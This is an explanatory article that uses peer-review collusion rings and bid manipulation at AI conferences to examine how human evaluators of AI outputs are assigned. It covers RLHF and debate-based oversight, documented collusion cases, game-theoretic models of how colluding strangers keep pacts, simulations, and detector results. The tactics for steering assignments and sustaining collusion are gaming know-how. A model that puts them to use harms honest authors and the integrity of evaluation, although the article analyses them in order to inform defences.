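# Assigning Human Evaluators to AI Outputs: Lessons from Peer-Review Collusion Rings

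## How do conferences decide who reviews what, and why compare this with rating AI outputs?

In peer review, researchers judge other researchers' work before it is published. Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences rather than in journals, and the organisers of a large conference have only a few months to find several suitable reviewers for each of thousands of papers. They use software for most of the matching and let reviewers influence it by stating which papers they would like to review. Some reviewers have abused that influence to get assigned papers by friends or partners. A collusion ring is a group whose members secretly agree to do this and to review one another's work favourably.

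AI developers also depend on human judgment. They ask people to compare a model's answers, grade them or provoke bad ones, and somebody has to decide who sees which answer. Conference organisers have struggled with similar decisions for years and published much of what they learned, so their experience is a sensible place to look for weaknesses in the AI case, and perhaps for remedies. In both settings, the evaluator is the person who judges, and the assignment is the decision about who judges what.

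### From submission to decision

Submissions to the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, is of similar size. For its 2026 edition, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each (ICLR, 2026).

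Authors first upload a paper without their names on it. Review at these conferences is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's identities. NeurIPS (2026) forbids reviewers to search for the authors' identities, but it lets authors post a copy of the paper online with their names on it. Anonymity therefore depends on people respecting it, and an author can still tell a friend the paper's title.

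Conferences then check for conflicts of interest. Authors and reviewers list their employers and personal ties in profiles on OpenReview, the website that hosts the process. NeurIPS rules out a match if the author and reviewer have shared an institution or written a research article together in the past three years, or if they have a family, close personal, or doctoral supervisor-student relationship.

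Self-reporting leaves gaps. In *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences*, Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues (2022) describe how they filled some of these gaps at the 2021 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which several of them helped run. They searched a public bibliography for past co-authors and inferred who had supervised whom. They counted someone as a reviewer's supervisor if that person had started publishing at least five years before the reviewer, had at least ten more papers, and had co-written at least three of the reviewer's first ten. This kind of search can't detect a friendship between people who have never written a paper together.

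Reviewers then bid, which means they state whether they want to review particular papers. According to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2022), they look at titles, subject areas and abstracts and choose from options such as "not willing", "in a pinch", "willing" and "eager". The paper also explains why organisers keep bidding. Bids let reviewers correct text matching when it misjudges their expertise, and they reveal interests that reviewers' past papers do not show. Reviewers also report more confidence in their reviews of papers they bid on. In a letter responding to reports of authors coordinating their bids, AAAI (2026) restated that bidding is meant to find reviewers with expertise and real interest.

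Software uses the bids and the texts to compute a similarity score for each pair of reviewer and paper, which measures how well they suit each other. *Improving Robustness in Paper–Reviewer Assignment for AAAI 2026* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for that conference. A text-matching program compares the paper with the reviewer's earlier work and produces a score between 0 and 1. The software then raises that score to a power that depends on the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing", 0.67 for "in a pinch", 1 for no bid and 20 for "not willing". A power below 1 increases a score in this range, so a text score of 0.5 becomes 0.84 with an eager bid and 0.76 with a willing one. It stays at 0.5 without a bid and drops to almost zero if the reviewer is not willing.

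An optimisation program uses the scores to assign papers to reviewers. ICML, the International Conference on Machine Learning, aimed for five or six papers per reviewer in 2026. NeurIPS gave reviewers about four weeks, from 29 May to 25 June. A NeurIPS review contains written comments, an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a rating of the reviewer's confidence.

Authors reply to the reviews, then discuss the paper online with the reviewers and the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees it. The reviewers and area chair then continue the discussion without the authors. Reviewers may revise their reviews during this process. The area chair recommends acceptance or rejection, a senior area chair checks that recommendations are consistent, and the program chairs, who run the conference, help decide the hard cases. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that area chairs rarely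 overrule a unanimous panel. A handful of reviewers who agree can therefore usually decide whether a paper is accepted.

In 2026 ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of its valid submissions. According to ICLR, institutions award jobs, tenure and grant money, among other things, partly based on such acceptances.

### The assignment problem

The optimisation step has a standard mathematical form, which Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment*. Write S(p,r) for the similarity score of paper p and reviewer r. Let x(p,r) be 1 if reviewer r gets paper p, and 0 if not. The program chooses the values of x that

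maximise the sum of x(p,r) · S(p,r) over all papers and reviewers

under these conditions:

- Each paper p gets a fixed number of reviewers, so the sum of x(p,r) over all reviewers equals that number.
- Each reviewer r has a load limit, so the sum of x(p,r) over all papers does not exceed it.
- For every pair with a conflict of interest, x(p,r) = 0.

The sum is the assignment quality. Researchers usually state it as a share of the highest total that the scores allow.

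Take three papers and three reviewers, A, B and C, where each paper needs one reviewer and each reviewer takes one paper. These are the similarity scores:

| Reviewer | Paper 1 | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Six assignments are possible. The best gives paper 1 to A, paper 2 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total of 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.2. If A and B swap papers, the total is 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.0. The other four total 1.7, 1.5, 1.2 and 1.2.

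Reviewer B's highest score is for paper 1, but B gets paper 2 because moving B to paper 1 would add 0.1 on B's side and subtract 0.3 on A's. B's assignment therefore depends on A's scores as well as B's own. It also depends on both reviewers' conflicts of interest. If A once wrote a paper with an author of paper 1, A can't review paper 1, so the best remaining total is 2.0 and paper 1 goes to B.

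Even for twenty thousand papers, a computer can find the best assignment without listing every possibility, because the problem is a linear program, a type for which fast methods exist. Its structure also guarantees a best solution made up entirely of zeros and ones, so each reviewer is either assigned to a paper or not. AAAI used this version in 2025. For the 2026 conference, where the first round alone involved 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers, the organisers switched to an amended version.

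The total score can be high even when one paper has poorly matched reviewers, so some researchers maximise the score of the worst-served paper instead, as Leyton-Brown and colleagues note. Apart from ties, the standard method always produces the same assignment from the same scores, so anyone who knew all the scores could work out the assignment in advance.

### Human judgment in AI development

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. This alone does not make it helpful or safe, so developers train it further. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second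 model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its answers more highly.

The preferences come from labellers, people whom developers pay to compare, score or correct AI outputs. Usually, a labeller sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because there is no single correct answer for qualities such as politeness or harmlessness.

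The Bradley–Terry–Luce model is a common way to turn the choices into scores. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, the probability that a person prefers a is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. This basic version has no term for who made a choice, so a careless or dishonest comparison counts as much as a careful one.

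Developers must decide how many labellers to use, what qualifications to require and whether to select them at random. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the answers depend on what the judgments are for. If labellers stand in for the designers, they should be people likely to judge as the designers would. If they supply evidence on a difficult factual matter, they should know the subject. If they have some authority of their own as representatives of the public, random or representative selection matters most. Peer review fits the second case best, since organisers want reviewers who know the field.

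RLHF is only one part of current training. When a program can check an answer, as it often can in mathematics, developers can base the reward on that check instead of a labeller's opinion. According to Lambert, human preferences contribute mostly to style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

People also judge models outside RLHF. Red-teamers try to make a model misbehave, for example by getting it to give dangerous instructions, so that developers can fix the fault. Expert raters grade answers that a layperson could not assess. For example, a physician might score medical advice.

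Some AI work is too long or too hard for anyone to check unaided. Methods that help people judge it anyway are called scalable oversight. One of them is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which human judges made 507 judgments on little-known topics in science and technology. They designed the experiments so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Among people who judged alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not improve.

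AI judges gave mixed results in the same project. Without any planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which studied claims about COVID-19, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

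### Why the two are comparable

Reviewers are increasingly scarce. At ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles submissions for language-processing conferences, submissions grew by 62% to 17,087 between the January and May 2026 cycles, while the reviewer pool grew by 23% to 10,636, according to ARR's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026). AI developers face a similar shortage when judging an answer takes a specialist, and a worse one in scalable oversight, where by definition nobody is qualified to judge unaided. The large number of items also pushes both conferences and AI developers towards automated matching, though labelling companies differ in how much choice they leave to workers.

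In both settings, the outcome depends on who judges. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent papers to two independent committees. Leyton-Brown and colleagues recount that the committees agreed on the strongest and weakest papers, but that one accepted many borderline papers the other rejected. In the debate experiments, the same methods helped some judges and not others. Anyone who can influence the choice of evaluator can therefore influence the result without changing the work.

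The main difference is what evaluators stand to gain. A conference reviewer is often also an author with a paper in the same competition, and organisers insist on this. Under the rules that Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, each paper's authors must nominate a qualified reviewer, and anyone who submits four or more papers must serve in some role, with exceptions. According to ICLR, about 80% of its 2026 submissions had an author on the reviewing committee.

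In a collusion ring, reviewers who have also submitted papers trade favourable reviews. Most AI rating work has no direct counterpart to this exchange, because a labeller who compares two chatbot answers has normally written neither and has no entry of their own for a colleague to favour. A labeller's motive to cheat would have to come from somewhere else, such as the pay or an outsider with a stake in the result.

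## What have collusion rings done, and what holds them together?

*Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) gives the best-known description of a collusion ring. Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped organise several large conferences, wrote about a ring at one conference in artificial intelligence and machine learning. Its members told one another the titles of the papers they had submitted, which defeated the anonymity of the review. They hid their conflicts of interest and bid on one another's papers, sometimes from duplicate accounts. Members who were assigned the papers they wanted then wrote very positive reviews, and some may have lobbied area chairs in private.

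Members also occasionally sent threatening emails to honest reviewers whose identities they had discovered and who they thought would give in. Some members changed their names in the conference software during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for defending weak papers.

Littman did not name the conference or investigate the ring personally. His account is second-hand but credible, because the program chairs had discovered and documented the ring and he saw no reason to doubt them. They had not made the details public. An interview in Times Higher Education's *Researchers 'plot promotions using conference collusion rings'* (2021) adds that three conferences held in 2019 had found evidence of such practices. After the article appeared, many researchers wrote to Littman about similar behaviour in other parts of computer science. This was therefore probably not the only ring, but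 the letters don't show how common rings are.

### The computer-architecture case

Littman wrote the article because of a case in computer architecture. He wrote that a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than continue in a possible collusion ring. The *SIGARCH/TCCA statement on investigating reviewing irregularities* announced an inquiry "in light of" a PhD student's death. Falsafi and Torrellas, who wrote the statement, chaired the computer architecture groups of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE).

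A committee appointed by the two groups investigated how the 2019 International Symposium on Computer Architecture (ISCA) had reviewed one accepted paper, according to ACM SIGARCH's *Outcome of investigation on ISCA 2019 paper*. The committee interviewed reviewers and finished in December 2019 without finding tangible evidence of wrongdoing.

A month later an anonymous blogger posted confidential material from the conference, including reviewers' comments and authors' names. A witness whom the committee had not interviewed also came to light. ACM then hired lawyers and forensic investigators. They contacted about 75 members of the ISCA program committee, interviewed roughly 20 people and examined several devices, spending more than 800 hours in all. ACM's *Public Announcement of the Results of the Joint Investigative Committee (JIC) Investigation* (2021) gives the conclusions of its publications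 board, which found "clear and convincing evidence" that:

- several people had repeatedly shared reviewers' names and scores, and had colluded to support a submission by asking others to draft messages for the review system;
- an author had coerced a co-author into going ahead with a submission, although the co-author had repeatedly doubted that the results were correct;
- people had also breached reviewer confidentiality at two other architecture conferences, in 2017 and 2019.

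Penalties ranged from warning letters to a 15-year ban on publishing and reviewing with ACM. Some recipients appealed their penalties, and ACM's president upheld every decision.

This is the firmest public finding of collusion in computer science reviewing, but it covers less than Littman's account. ACM did not report that anyone had manipulated bids or traded reviews. The investigators saw signs of other wrongdoing that they could not tie to particular people. The announcement does not mention the student's death, so it neither supports nor contradicts Littman's suggestion about it.

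The case also shows that an investigation that finds nothing can be weak evidence that no collusion took place. The first committee asked people what they knew and learned nothing, and the evidence came out only after a leak and a forensic search. Organisers of ordinary conferences lack the money and legal help for an investigation on that scale.

Suspicion in the field continued in November 2020, when T. N. Vijaykumar published a blog post about another architecture conference, entitled "Potential Organized Fraud in On-Going ASPLOS Reviews". The program chairs had abolished bidding for ASPLOS 2021 and made all the assignments themselves, so that reviewers could not ask for their friends' papers. Vijaykumar alleged only potential fraud in the title, and no official finding on it has been published.

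### False identities and leaked names

Littman mentioned duplicate accounts in passing, and a more serious form of them turned up later. OpenReview staff investigated several AI conferences in early 2024 and again in April 2025, and found 94 reviewer profiles with fake identities. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A dishonest researcher signs up as a reviewer using a real colleague's name and publication record, but with an email address that the researcher controls. Under this false identity, the researcher then tries to get assigned their own papers and praises them.

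All 94 profiles had a working email address that OpenReview had checked. In 92 cases the address belonged to a reputable university, and in the other two to a defunct institution. Many of the impostors had exploited a service that lets university members create extra addresses, choosing one that resembled another person's name. Some people ran several false profiles.

A researcher can carry out most of this scheme alone, which makes it simpler than a ring. Shah and colleagues also describe a variant in which two dishonest researchers review each other's work in this way. They do not report how many people were behind the 94 profiles, how many of the profiles belonged to such partnerships, or how many papers were accepted as a result.

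ICLR's 2024 organisers found evidence, partly through automated searches, that groups of reviewers and authors were colluding. They set up a committee to review the cases, and they had reason to believe that the same thing was happening at many other leading AI conferences.

A different kind of collusion became possible on 27 November 2025, when the organisers of ICLR 2026 learned of a bug in OpenReview that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour. By then somebody had copied the details of more than ten thousand ICLR papers, 45% of the conference by ICLR's count, and the data was circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. According to NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, the bug had also exposed reviewers at many other AI conferences.

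ICLR immediately received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. People who were neither authors nor reviewers also harassed and intimidated reviewers, and offered bribes to several. The organisers heard that people might have known about the bug since 11 November, so any score change during the discussion period was suspect.

ICLR's organisers stopped the discussion and restored all reviews and scores to their state before it began. Starting again with new reviewers would have been simplest, but they judged that it would take too much of reviewers' time. They also gave every paper a new area chair, whose name the outsiders would not know. The new area chairs read the authors' replies and the discussion so far, and judged how it would probably have ended. Restoring the scores protected decisions from bribed or frightened reviewers, but it also cancelled changes that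 reviewers had made for good reasons.

ICLR banned the person who had spread the names and rejected papers by members of its community who had tried to collude. Many of the cases came from outside that community, according to ICLR's later review of the process. The attempts are well documented because the organisers dealt with them directly, but ICLR did not publish a count or say whether any reviewer took a bribe. Nobody needed to manipulate an assignment, because once the names were out, people could approach the reviewers who already had the papers.

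### Bidding pacts between strangers

The newest reports are about bidding. *CABAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) says that the organisers of the 2027 AAAI conference (AAAI-27) issued a public statement on possible collusion on 28 July 2026. In a follow-up letter in August, AAAI described reports and supporting evidence that people were using outside channels to coordinate their bids, apparently to create 2-cycles, in which two authors review each other's papers. AAAI referred the reports to its ethics process, reminded participants that penalties could include multi-year bans, and announced new assignment rules against 2-cycles.

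In the letter, the AAAI organisers wrote that the discussions "may be attempting" to create 2-cycles. They did not announce any confirmed pact, and 2-cycles can arise innocently in a small field.

Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found public posts on social platforms in which reviewers seek strangers to collude with at a specific conference. They propose that each bid on the other's paper and give it a high score if assigned to review it. Such posts appear in every submission cycle, on platforms including WhatsApp, Telegram and X. The paper reproduces three threads, translated and slightly reworded, with the conferences' names removed, which protects the people involved but prevents anyone else from checking the threads. The posts are evidence that people offer these bargains, but they do not show how many pairs carried one out.

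There is no reliable estimate of how common collusion is. Official complaints are a poor guide. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* lists 82 new complaints of publishing misconduct for the 2025 fiscal year, up from 15 in 2017, but only 14 of the 82 concerned peer review, a category that includes much besides collusion. Most of the year's complaints were still unresolved, and the rise may also mean that people have become more willing to complain. Conferences have better data in their bidding records, but a bid made out of interest looks the same as one made under a secret agreement.

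### Why a one-off bargain should fail

The people in these threads sort themselves by subject area, because a reviewer is unlikely to get a paper from a distant field. They also worry that the person answering may report them. One person replied by asking why a stranger would keep the bargain, which is the central question of Xing and Brian's study.

Earlier researchers assumed that members of collusion rings already knew and trusted one another. Xing and Brian instead model collusion between strangers in four stages. Someone posts an offer, the partners exchange the identifiers of their papers, each bids on the other's paper, and each reviews it if assigned to it. The partners have no history of working together that would lead conference software to keep them apart.

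Suppose that two partners have each got the other's paper. Let a favourable review of one's own paper be worth 1. Writing a false one costs 0.4 in extra effort, because it has to convince the other reviewers and the area chair, and 0.1 in expected punishment. Each partner's payoff then depends on what both do:

| | Partner inflates | Partner is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Inflate | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Be honest | 1 | 0 |

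In either column, a colluder's payoff is 0.5 higher for an honest review. Once the papers have been handed out, the favourable review that a colluder wants depends only on the partner's decision, so writing an inflated review in return just lowers the colluder's own payoff. Both would be better off if both inflated than if both were honest, but each does better individually by being honest, which makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma. Raising the value of a favourable review from 1 to 10 would not change the incentive to be honest, because it adds the same amount to both figures in the left-hand column.

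The earlier stages then fail as well. A reviewer who expects an honest review from the partner gains nothing by bidding on the partner's paper. Without bids, authors have no reason to post an offer or to give a stranger evidence of cheating by revealing which paper is theirs. If the partners deal with each other only once and never learn what the other did, the model predicts no collusion, whatever a publication is worth.

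This argument holds only if people care solely about their own payoffs. It also leaves out the discussion period, as Xing and Brian acknowledge. Reviewers can still revise their scores during that period, so a partner who has seen a disappointing review might retaliate within the same conference. That would give even a one-off pact some protection.

### How repetition rescues it

People evidently do post offers, so partners must have a reason to keep their word. Xing and Brian point to three features of conferences. Authors always see the reviews of their own papers. Major conferences have deadlines two to three months apart, so the same partners can trade again soon. Recruitment groups also persist between conferences, so their members can name anyone who accepted help and gave an honest score in return.

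In the repeated version, partners cooperate until one of them cheats, and then never again. Whether this works depends on how much they value future rounds. The formula uses these symbols:

- b is the value to a colluder of one inflated review of their own paper.
- ρ (rho) is the probability that a collusive bid succeeds, meaning that the bidder gets the partner's paper.
- κ (kappa) is the expected punishment for writing one inflated review: the probability of detection, d, times the size of the penalty, π.
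- c_e is the extra effort of writing a convincing inflated review.
- c_b is the cost of using up a bid on the partner's paper instead of one the reviewer would like to read.
- δ (delta) is the discount factor, the weight a colluder gives to a benefit in the next round compared with the same benefit now. It covers both impatience and the chance that the partnership ends before the next deadline.

In each round a cooperating partner can expect a gain of ρb, because the other partner gets their paper with probability ρ. The expected cost is ρ(κ + c_e) + c_b, because the bid costs something every time and the false review only when the bid succeeds. Call the gain g and the cost w. Cooperating for ever is worth (g − w)/(1 − δ). A partner who cheats saves the cost and still collects g this round, but gets nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as cheating when (g − w)/(1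 − δ) ≥ g, which simplifies to δ ≥ w/g. Written out, the discount factor must be at least

δ* = (κ + c_e)/b + c_b/(ρb).

With the table's values of b = 1, κ = 0.1 and c_e = 0.4, plus c_b = 0.02 and ρ = 0.8, the gain per round is 0.8 and the cost is 0.42, so the threshold δ* is 0.525. The pact holds at a discount factor of 0.8, because cooperation is worth 0.38/0.2 = 1.9 and cheating is worth only 0.8.

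Pacts are easier to sustain when reviews take less effort to write. If a language model cuts the extra effort from 0.4 to 0.08, the threshold in this example falls from 0.525 to 0.205. If the paper's authors draft their own review and the colluder merely submits it, the effort is close to zero and the threshold falls to 0.125. Software for detecting machine-written text would not catch such a review, because a person wrote it.

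The same reasoning explains why someone would reveal their paper to a stranger. Let W be the value of a lasting partnership, L the loss from being reported and q the probability that the stranger is a genuine colluder. Revealing the paper is worthwhile if qW is at least (1 − q)L, so q must be at least L/(W + L). With W = 1.9, as above, and L = 3, q must be at least 61%. A person will accept more risk at the start when the partnership is more valuable.

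### How partners check on each other

Even in the repeated game, partners can't see each other's bids. A partner who doesn't get your paper may have bid and been unlucky, or may never have bid. Someone who quietly stops bidding avoids all the burdens of helping and can go on receiving favourable reviews as long as their partner stays patient.

Xing and Brian suppose that colluders respond with a simple rule: end the pact after the partner has missed your paper k rounds in a row. A small k punishes unlucky partners, and a large k lets cheats carry on for too long. There are two conditions:

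- Bad luck should rarely break an honest pact. The probability of k misses in a row by a partner who does bid is (1 − ρ)^k, and it must not exceed the false-break rate that the colluders will tolerate.
- Cheating must not pay. A partner who stops bidding collects g for k rounds and then nothing. This is no better than cooperating if δ^k is at least δ*.

With the same costs as before, a discount factor of 0.8, a tolerated false-break rate of 0.1, and bids that succeed with probability 0.8, the rule works with k = 2. One miss happens by chance 20% of the time, which is too often, but two in a row happen only 4% of the time. The partners can also wait for two misses, since 0.8² = 0.64 is above the threshold of 0.525, but not for three, since 0.8³ = 0.512 is below it.

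If the probability of success falls to 0.3, six misses in a row happen by chance 11.8% of the time and seven happen 8.2% of the time, so the partners must wait at least seven rounds. The threshold also rises to 0.567, and the longest wait they can sustain is still only two rounds.

| Probability that a bid succeeds | Threshold δ* | Fewest misses they must allow | Most misses they can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
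| 0.8 | 0.525 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.567 | 7 | 2 |

No value of k satisfies both conditions in the second case. The pact still looks profitable, since the discount factor of 0.8 is well above 0.567, but neither partner can stop the other from free-riding. This is Xing and Brian's most useful result for conference organisers, because randomised assignment, in which nobody can be sure of getting a given paper, lowers ρ. Researchers had valued randomisation for making each collusive bid less likely to succeed. In the model, it also leaves strangers unable to tell bad luck from betrayal. To get this second benefit, a conference should announce its limit on each reviewer's chance of getting a given paper, because the effect depends on what colluders believe.

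If anything, the calculation overstates what a pact is worth to colluders, because it treats the pact as permanent, although unlucky runs will sometimes end it.

A more doubtful assumption in the model is that colluders know for certain whether an assigned partner delivered a good review but can't verify bids. Because review is double-blind, a colluder who gets three lukewarm reviews may not know whether the partner wrote one of them, so cheating at the reviewing stage could be harder to spot than in the model. But partners could show each other their screens, which would reveal both reviews and bids, though a reviewer could still change a bid afterwards. If screen-sharing is common, randomised assignment damages trust less than it does in the model. Leaked reviewer names, like those that circulated at ISCA and ICLR, would also help partners check on each other.

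### What the simulations add

No conference publishes the bids and similarity scores needed to measure these effects directly, so Xing and Brian simulated a conference with 6,000 papers and 9,000 reviewers. Each paper received three reviews and the conference accepted 25% of submissions. They took these figures and the spread of scores from public data on real conferences.

Other inputs are assumptions. Xing and Brian set the penalty for a detected review at five times the value of a favourable one, the loss from being reported at three times, and the loss from placing a bid at 0.02 times. Nobody knows the true values. They also had to guess how much people differ in how they value publication and the future, which affects some results. When false reviews were written by hand, 68% of the simulated population could sustain collusion, but this figure ranged from 52% to 87% depending on how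 much people were assumed to differ in how they value publication. With machine help, the main estimate rose to 92%. The finding that machine help lets more people sustain collusion is more trustworthy than the percentages.

In the main experiments colluders made up 5% of the reviewers. Without a collusive bid, a reviewer had a 0.3% chance of getting the partner's paper. A plain bid raised this to 31%. The most elaborate strategy raised it to 67% by combining three tricks:

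- Colluders hid the collusive bid among bids on similar papers.
- They formed a ring in which each member helped the next, so that no two people reviewed each other.
- They manipulated the text-matching score. The simulation simply added 0.15 to it, without modelling how someone would achieve that.

For pairs of colluders, the probability of acceptance rose 3.2 percentage points, from 25.0% to 28.2%. Groups of four gained the most, at 4.8 points. Larger groups gained less because their members competed for the same three review slots. The pairs' gain is modest for one paper, but it takes little more than an exchange of messages and a false review.

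The elaborate strategy displaced 70 honest papers from the roughly 1,500 accepted, and pairs who hid their bids among others displaced 51. Both figures count displaced honest papers, not places gained by colluders. There were at most about 450 colluders with one paper each, so the pairs' gain of 3.2 points gave them at most about 14 extra acceptances. Since the number of accepted papers is fixed, other honest papers must have filled most of the 51 places. This probably happened because collusive bids also changed who reviewed many uninvolved papers, and a different reviewer can change the decision on a paper near the cut-off.

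The average quality of accepted papers fell by only 0.002 standard deviations, because the papers that lost their places were about as good as those that gained them. An organiser who looked only at average quality would not notice that dozens of authors had received a different decision. ICLR considered its response to the leak effective partly because acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as they had in earlier years. That is a sensible check for large distortions, but it too could easily miss a few dozen changed decisions.

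Zhou and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They simulated a small conference in which a language model played 140 reviewers of 100 artificial papers, and ran it once with honest reviewers and again with colluding ones. Collusion raised the share of targeted papers that got at least one friendly reviewer from under 30% to between 72% and 77%. On a ten-point scale, colluders scored those papers about two points higher than honest reviewers did. Yet even when half of the reviewers who had submitted papers were colluding, the list of the 30 highest-scoring papers matched an independent grader's list about as well as it did without collusion. Friendly reviewers were already common in the honest version because the conference was so small and the partners worked on similar topics, so the increase in friendly reviewers would not be the same size at a large conference.

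Xing and Brian also tested four kinds of detector, which looked for unusual bids, tightly connected groups of bidders, short cycles of people bidding on one another's papers, and reviewers assigned papers that suited them poorly. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of flagged people who are colluders with the share of colluders who get flagged, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. When the detectors could wrongly flag at most 5% of honest reviewers, the best score was 0.322, from the search for cycles among pairs who hid their bids. That search found 23% of the colluders, and 47% of the people it flagged were innocent.

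If organisers accept false alarms for up to 10% of honest reviewers, the best F1 rises to 0.567 for plain bidding and 0.551 for hidden bids. Colluders who hide their bids among too many others also become easier to detect, because a person who bids on many papers forms more accidental cycles. Against the elaborate strategy, however, no detector exceeded an F1 of 0.228 at any of the five false-alarm limits tested.

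Even against simple colluding pairs, banning 2-cycles (two people reviewing each other's papers) only reduced the success rate of bids from 31% to 26%. Without the ban, each partner has a 31% chance of getting the other's papers, so both succeed only about one time in ten. Most successful bids therefore help one partner at a time, and the ban does not block them. These one-sided favours are enough to sustain a pact if the partners expect to take turns over several conferences.

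Randomised assignment was more effective. When Xing and Brian limited every reviewer to roughly a 35% chance of getting any one paper, the success rate of the elaborate strategy fell from 67% to 31%. Honest reviewers still got papers that suited them 96.8% as well as before. The lower success rate also left colluders unable to police each other. Under the simulation's default values, they could previously have ended a pact after three, four or five misses. With randomisation, they had to allow at least seven but could still tolerate only five.

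## How far can a reviewer steer their own assignment?

Reviewers supply some of the numbers used to assign papers, though they do not choose which papers they get. In the example with three papers and three reviewers, B's highest score was for paper 1, yet the best assignment gave paper 1 to A and paper 2 to B. If B marks paper 2 as unwanted, B's score for it drops to 0, and the original assignment is worth only 0.9 + 0 + 0.6 = 1.5. The best assignment now gives paper 2 to A, paper 1 to B and paper 3 to C, for a total of 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.0, so B gets paper 1 without bidding for it.

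A did nothing and lost the paper that suited A best. By the original scores, the total fell from 2.2 to 2.0, or about 9%. The organisers can't see this loss because 2.0 is the highest total that the new scores allow, so the assignment quality is still measured as 100%.

Asking for paper 1 would not have worked under AAAI's 2026 formula. An eager bid would have raised B's score for it from 0.8 to 0.95 and the total with B on paper 1 to 2.15, still below 2.2. A "not willing" bid on paper 2 would have worked, because it would have cut B's score for that paper from 0.7 to 0.0008. An organiser who looked only for suspiciously keen bids would not have noticed B. At a real conference, however, B would have to refuse many papers, because the software could assign B to many others.

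### What an eager bid is worth

AAAI's formula raises the text score to a power set by the bid: 0.25 for "eager", 0.4 for "willing" and 1 for no bid. An eager reviewer with a text score of 0.5 therefore passes a better-matched reviewer at 0.8 who did not bid, by 0.84 to 0.80. In general, an eager bidder with text score s passes a non-bidder with text score t if s^0.25 is greater than t, which means that s must be greater than t^4. The same calculation for rivals who do bid gives these minimum text scores for the eager bidder:

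| Rival's text score | Rival did not bid | Rival bid "willing" | Rival bid "eager" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The advantage is large if well-matched reviewers have not bid, and it disappears if they have also bid eagerly. Xing and Brian point out that many submissions get very few positive bids, that reviewers give up nothing by bidding, and that nobody checks whether their interest is real. Reviewers can therefore most easily get themselves assigned to papers that few others have bid on.

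The formula somewhat limits the effect of bids. An eager bid raises a text score of 0.01 to 0.32, which would rarely be enough to get the assignment, and a score of zero stays at zero.

Bids clearly correlated with assignments at the real conference. Cui and colleagues found that more than half of the 16,010 AAAI reviewers who made at least one positive bid received only papers they had bid on, after AAAI had introduced randomised assignment and other protections. This doesn't show that bids caused all these matches, because reviewers tend to bid on papers that suit them anyway. It also doesn't show that a reviewer can count on getting a particular paper. Someone who bids on 40 papers and receives four of them, and no others, is included in that majority even though 36 of their bids failed.

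### Bidding on a single target

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Making Paper Reviewing Robust to Bid Manipulation Attacks*, measured a reviewer's chance of being assigned one chosen paper. Conferences keep their bids private, so the researchers simulated a conference with 2,446 published AI papers and 2,483 real authors as reviewers. They generated bids from the reviewers' citations and the overlap between texts, then adjusted the numbers to resemble those of a recent large conference. Each paper needed three reviewers, and nobody could take more than six papers. They calculated similarity scores with NeurIPS's 2014 formula, which combined subject areas, text matching and bids.

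Wu and colleagues had a dishonest reviewer bid "eager" on a target paper and nothing else. They tried this for 400 randomly chosen papers and grouped the reviewers by their original rank for each one. With honest bids, most assignments went to reviewers in the top seven, and those ranked between 16th and 31st had no chance. A dishonest bid gave that second group a chance of over 70%. Even reviewers ranked below about 2,000th, among the least suitable at the conference, succeeded 40% of the time.

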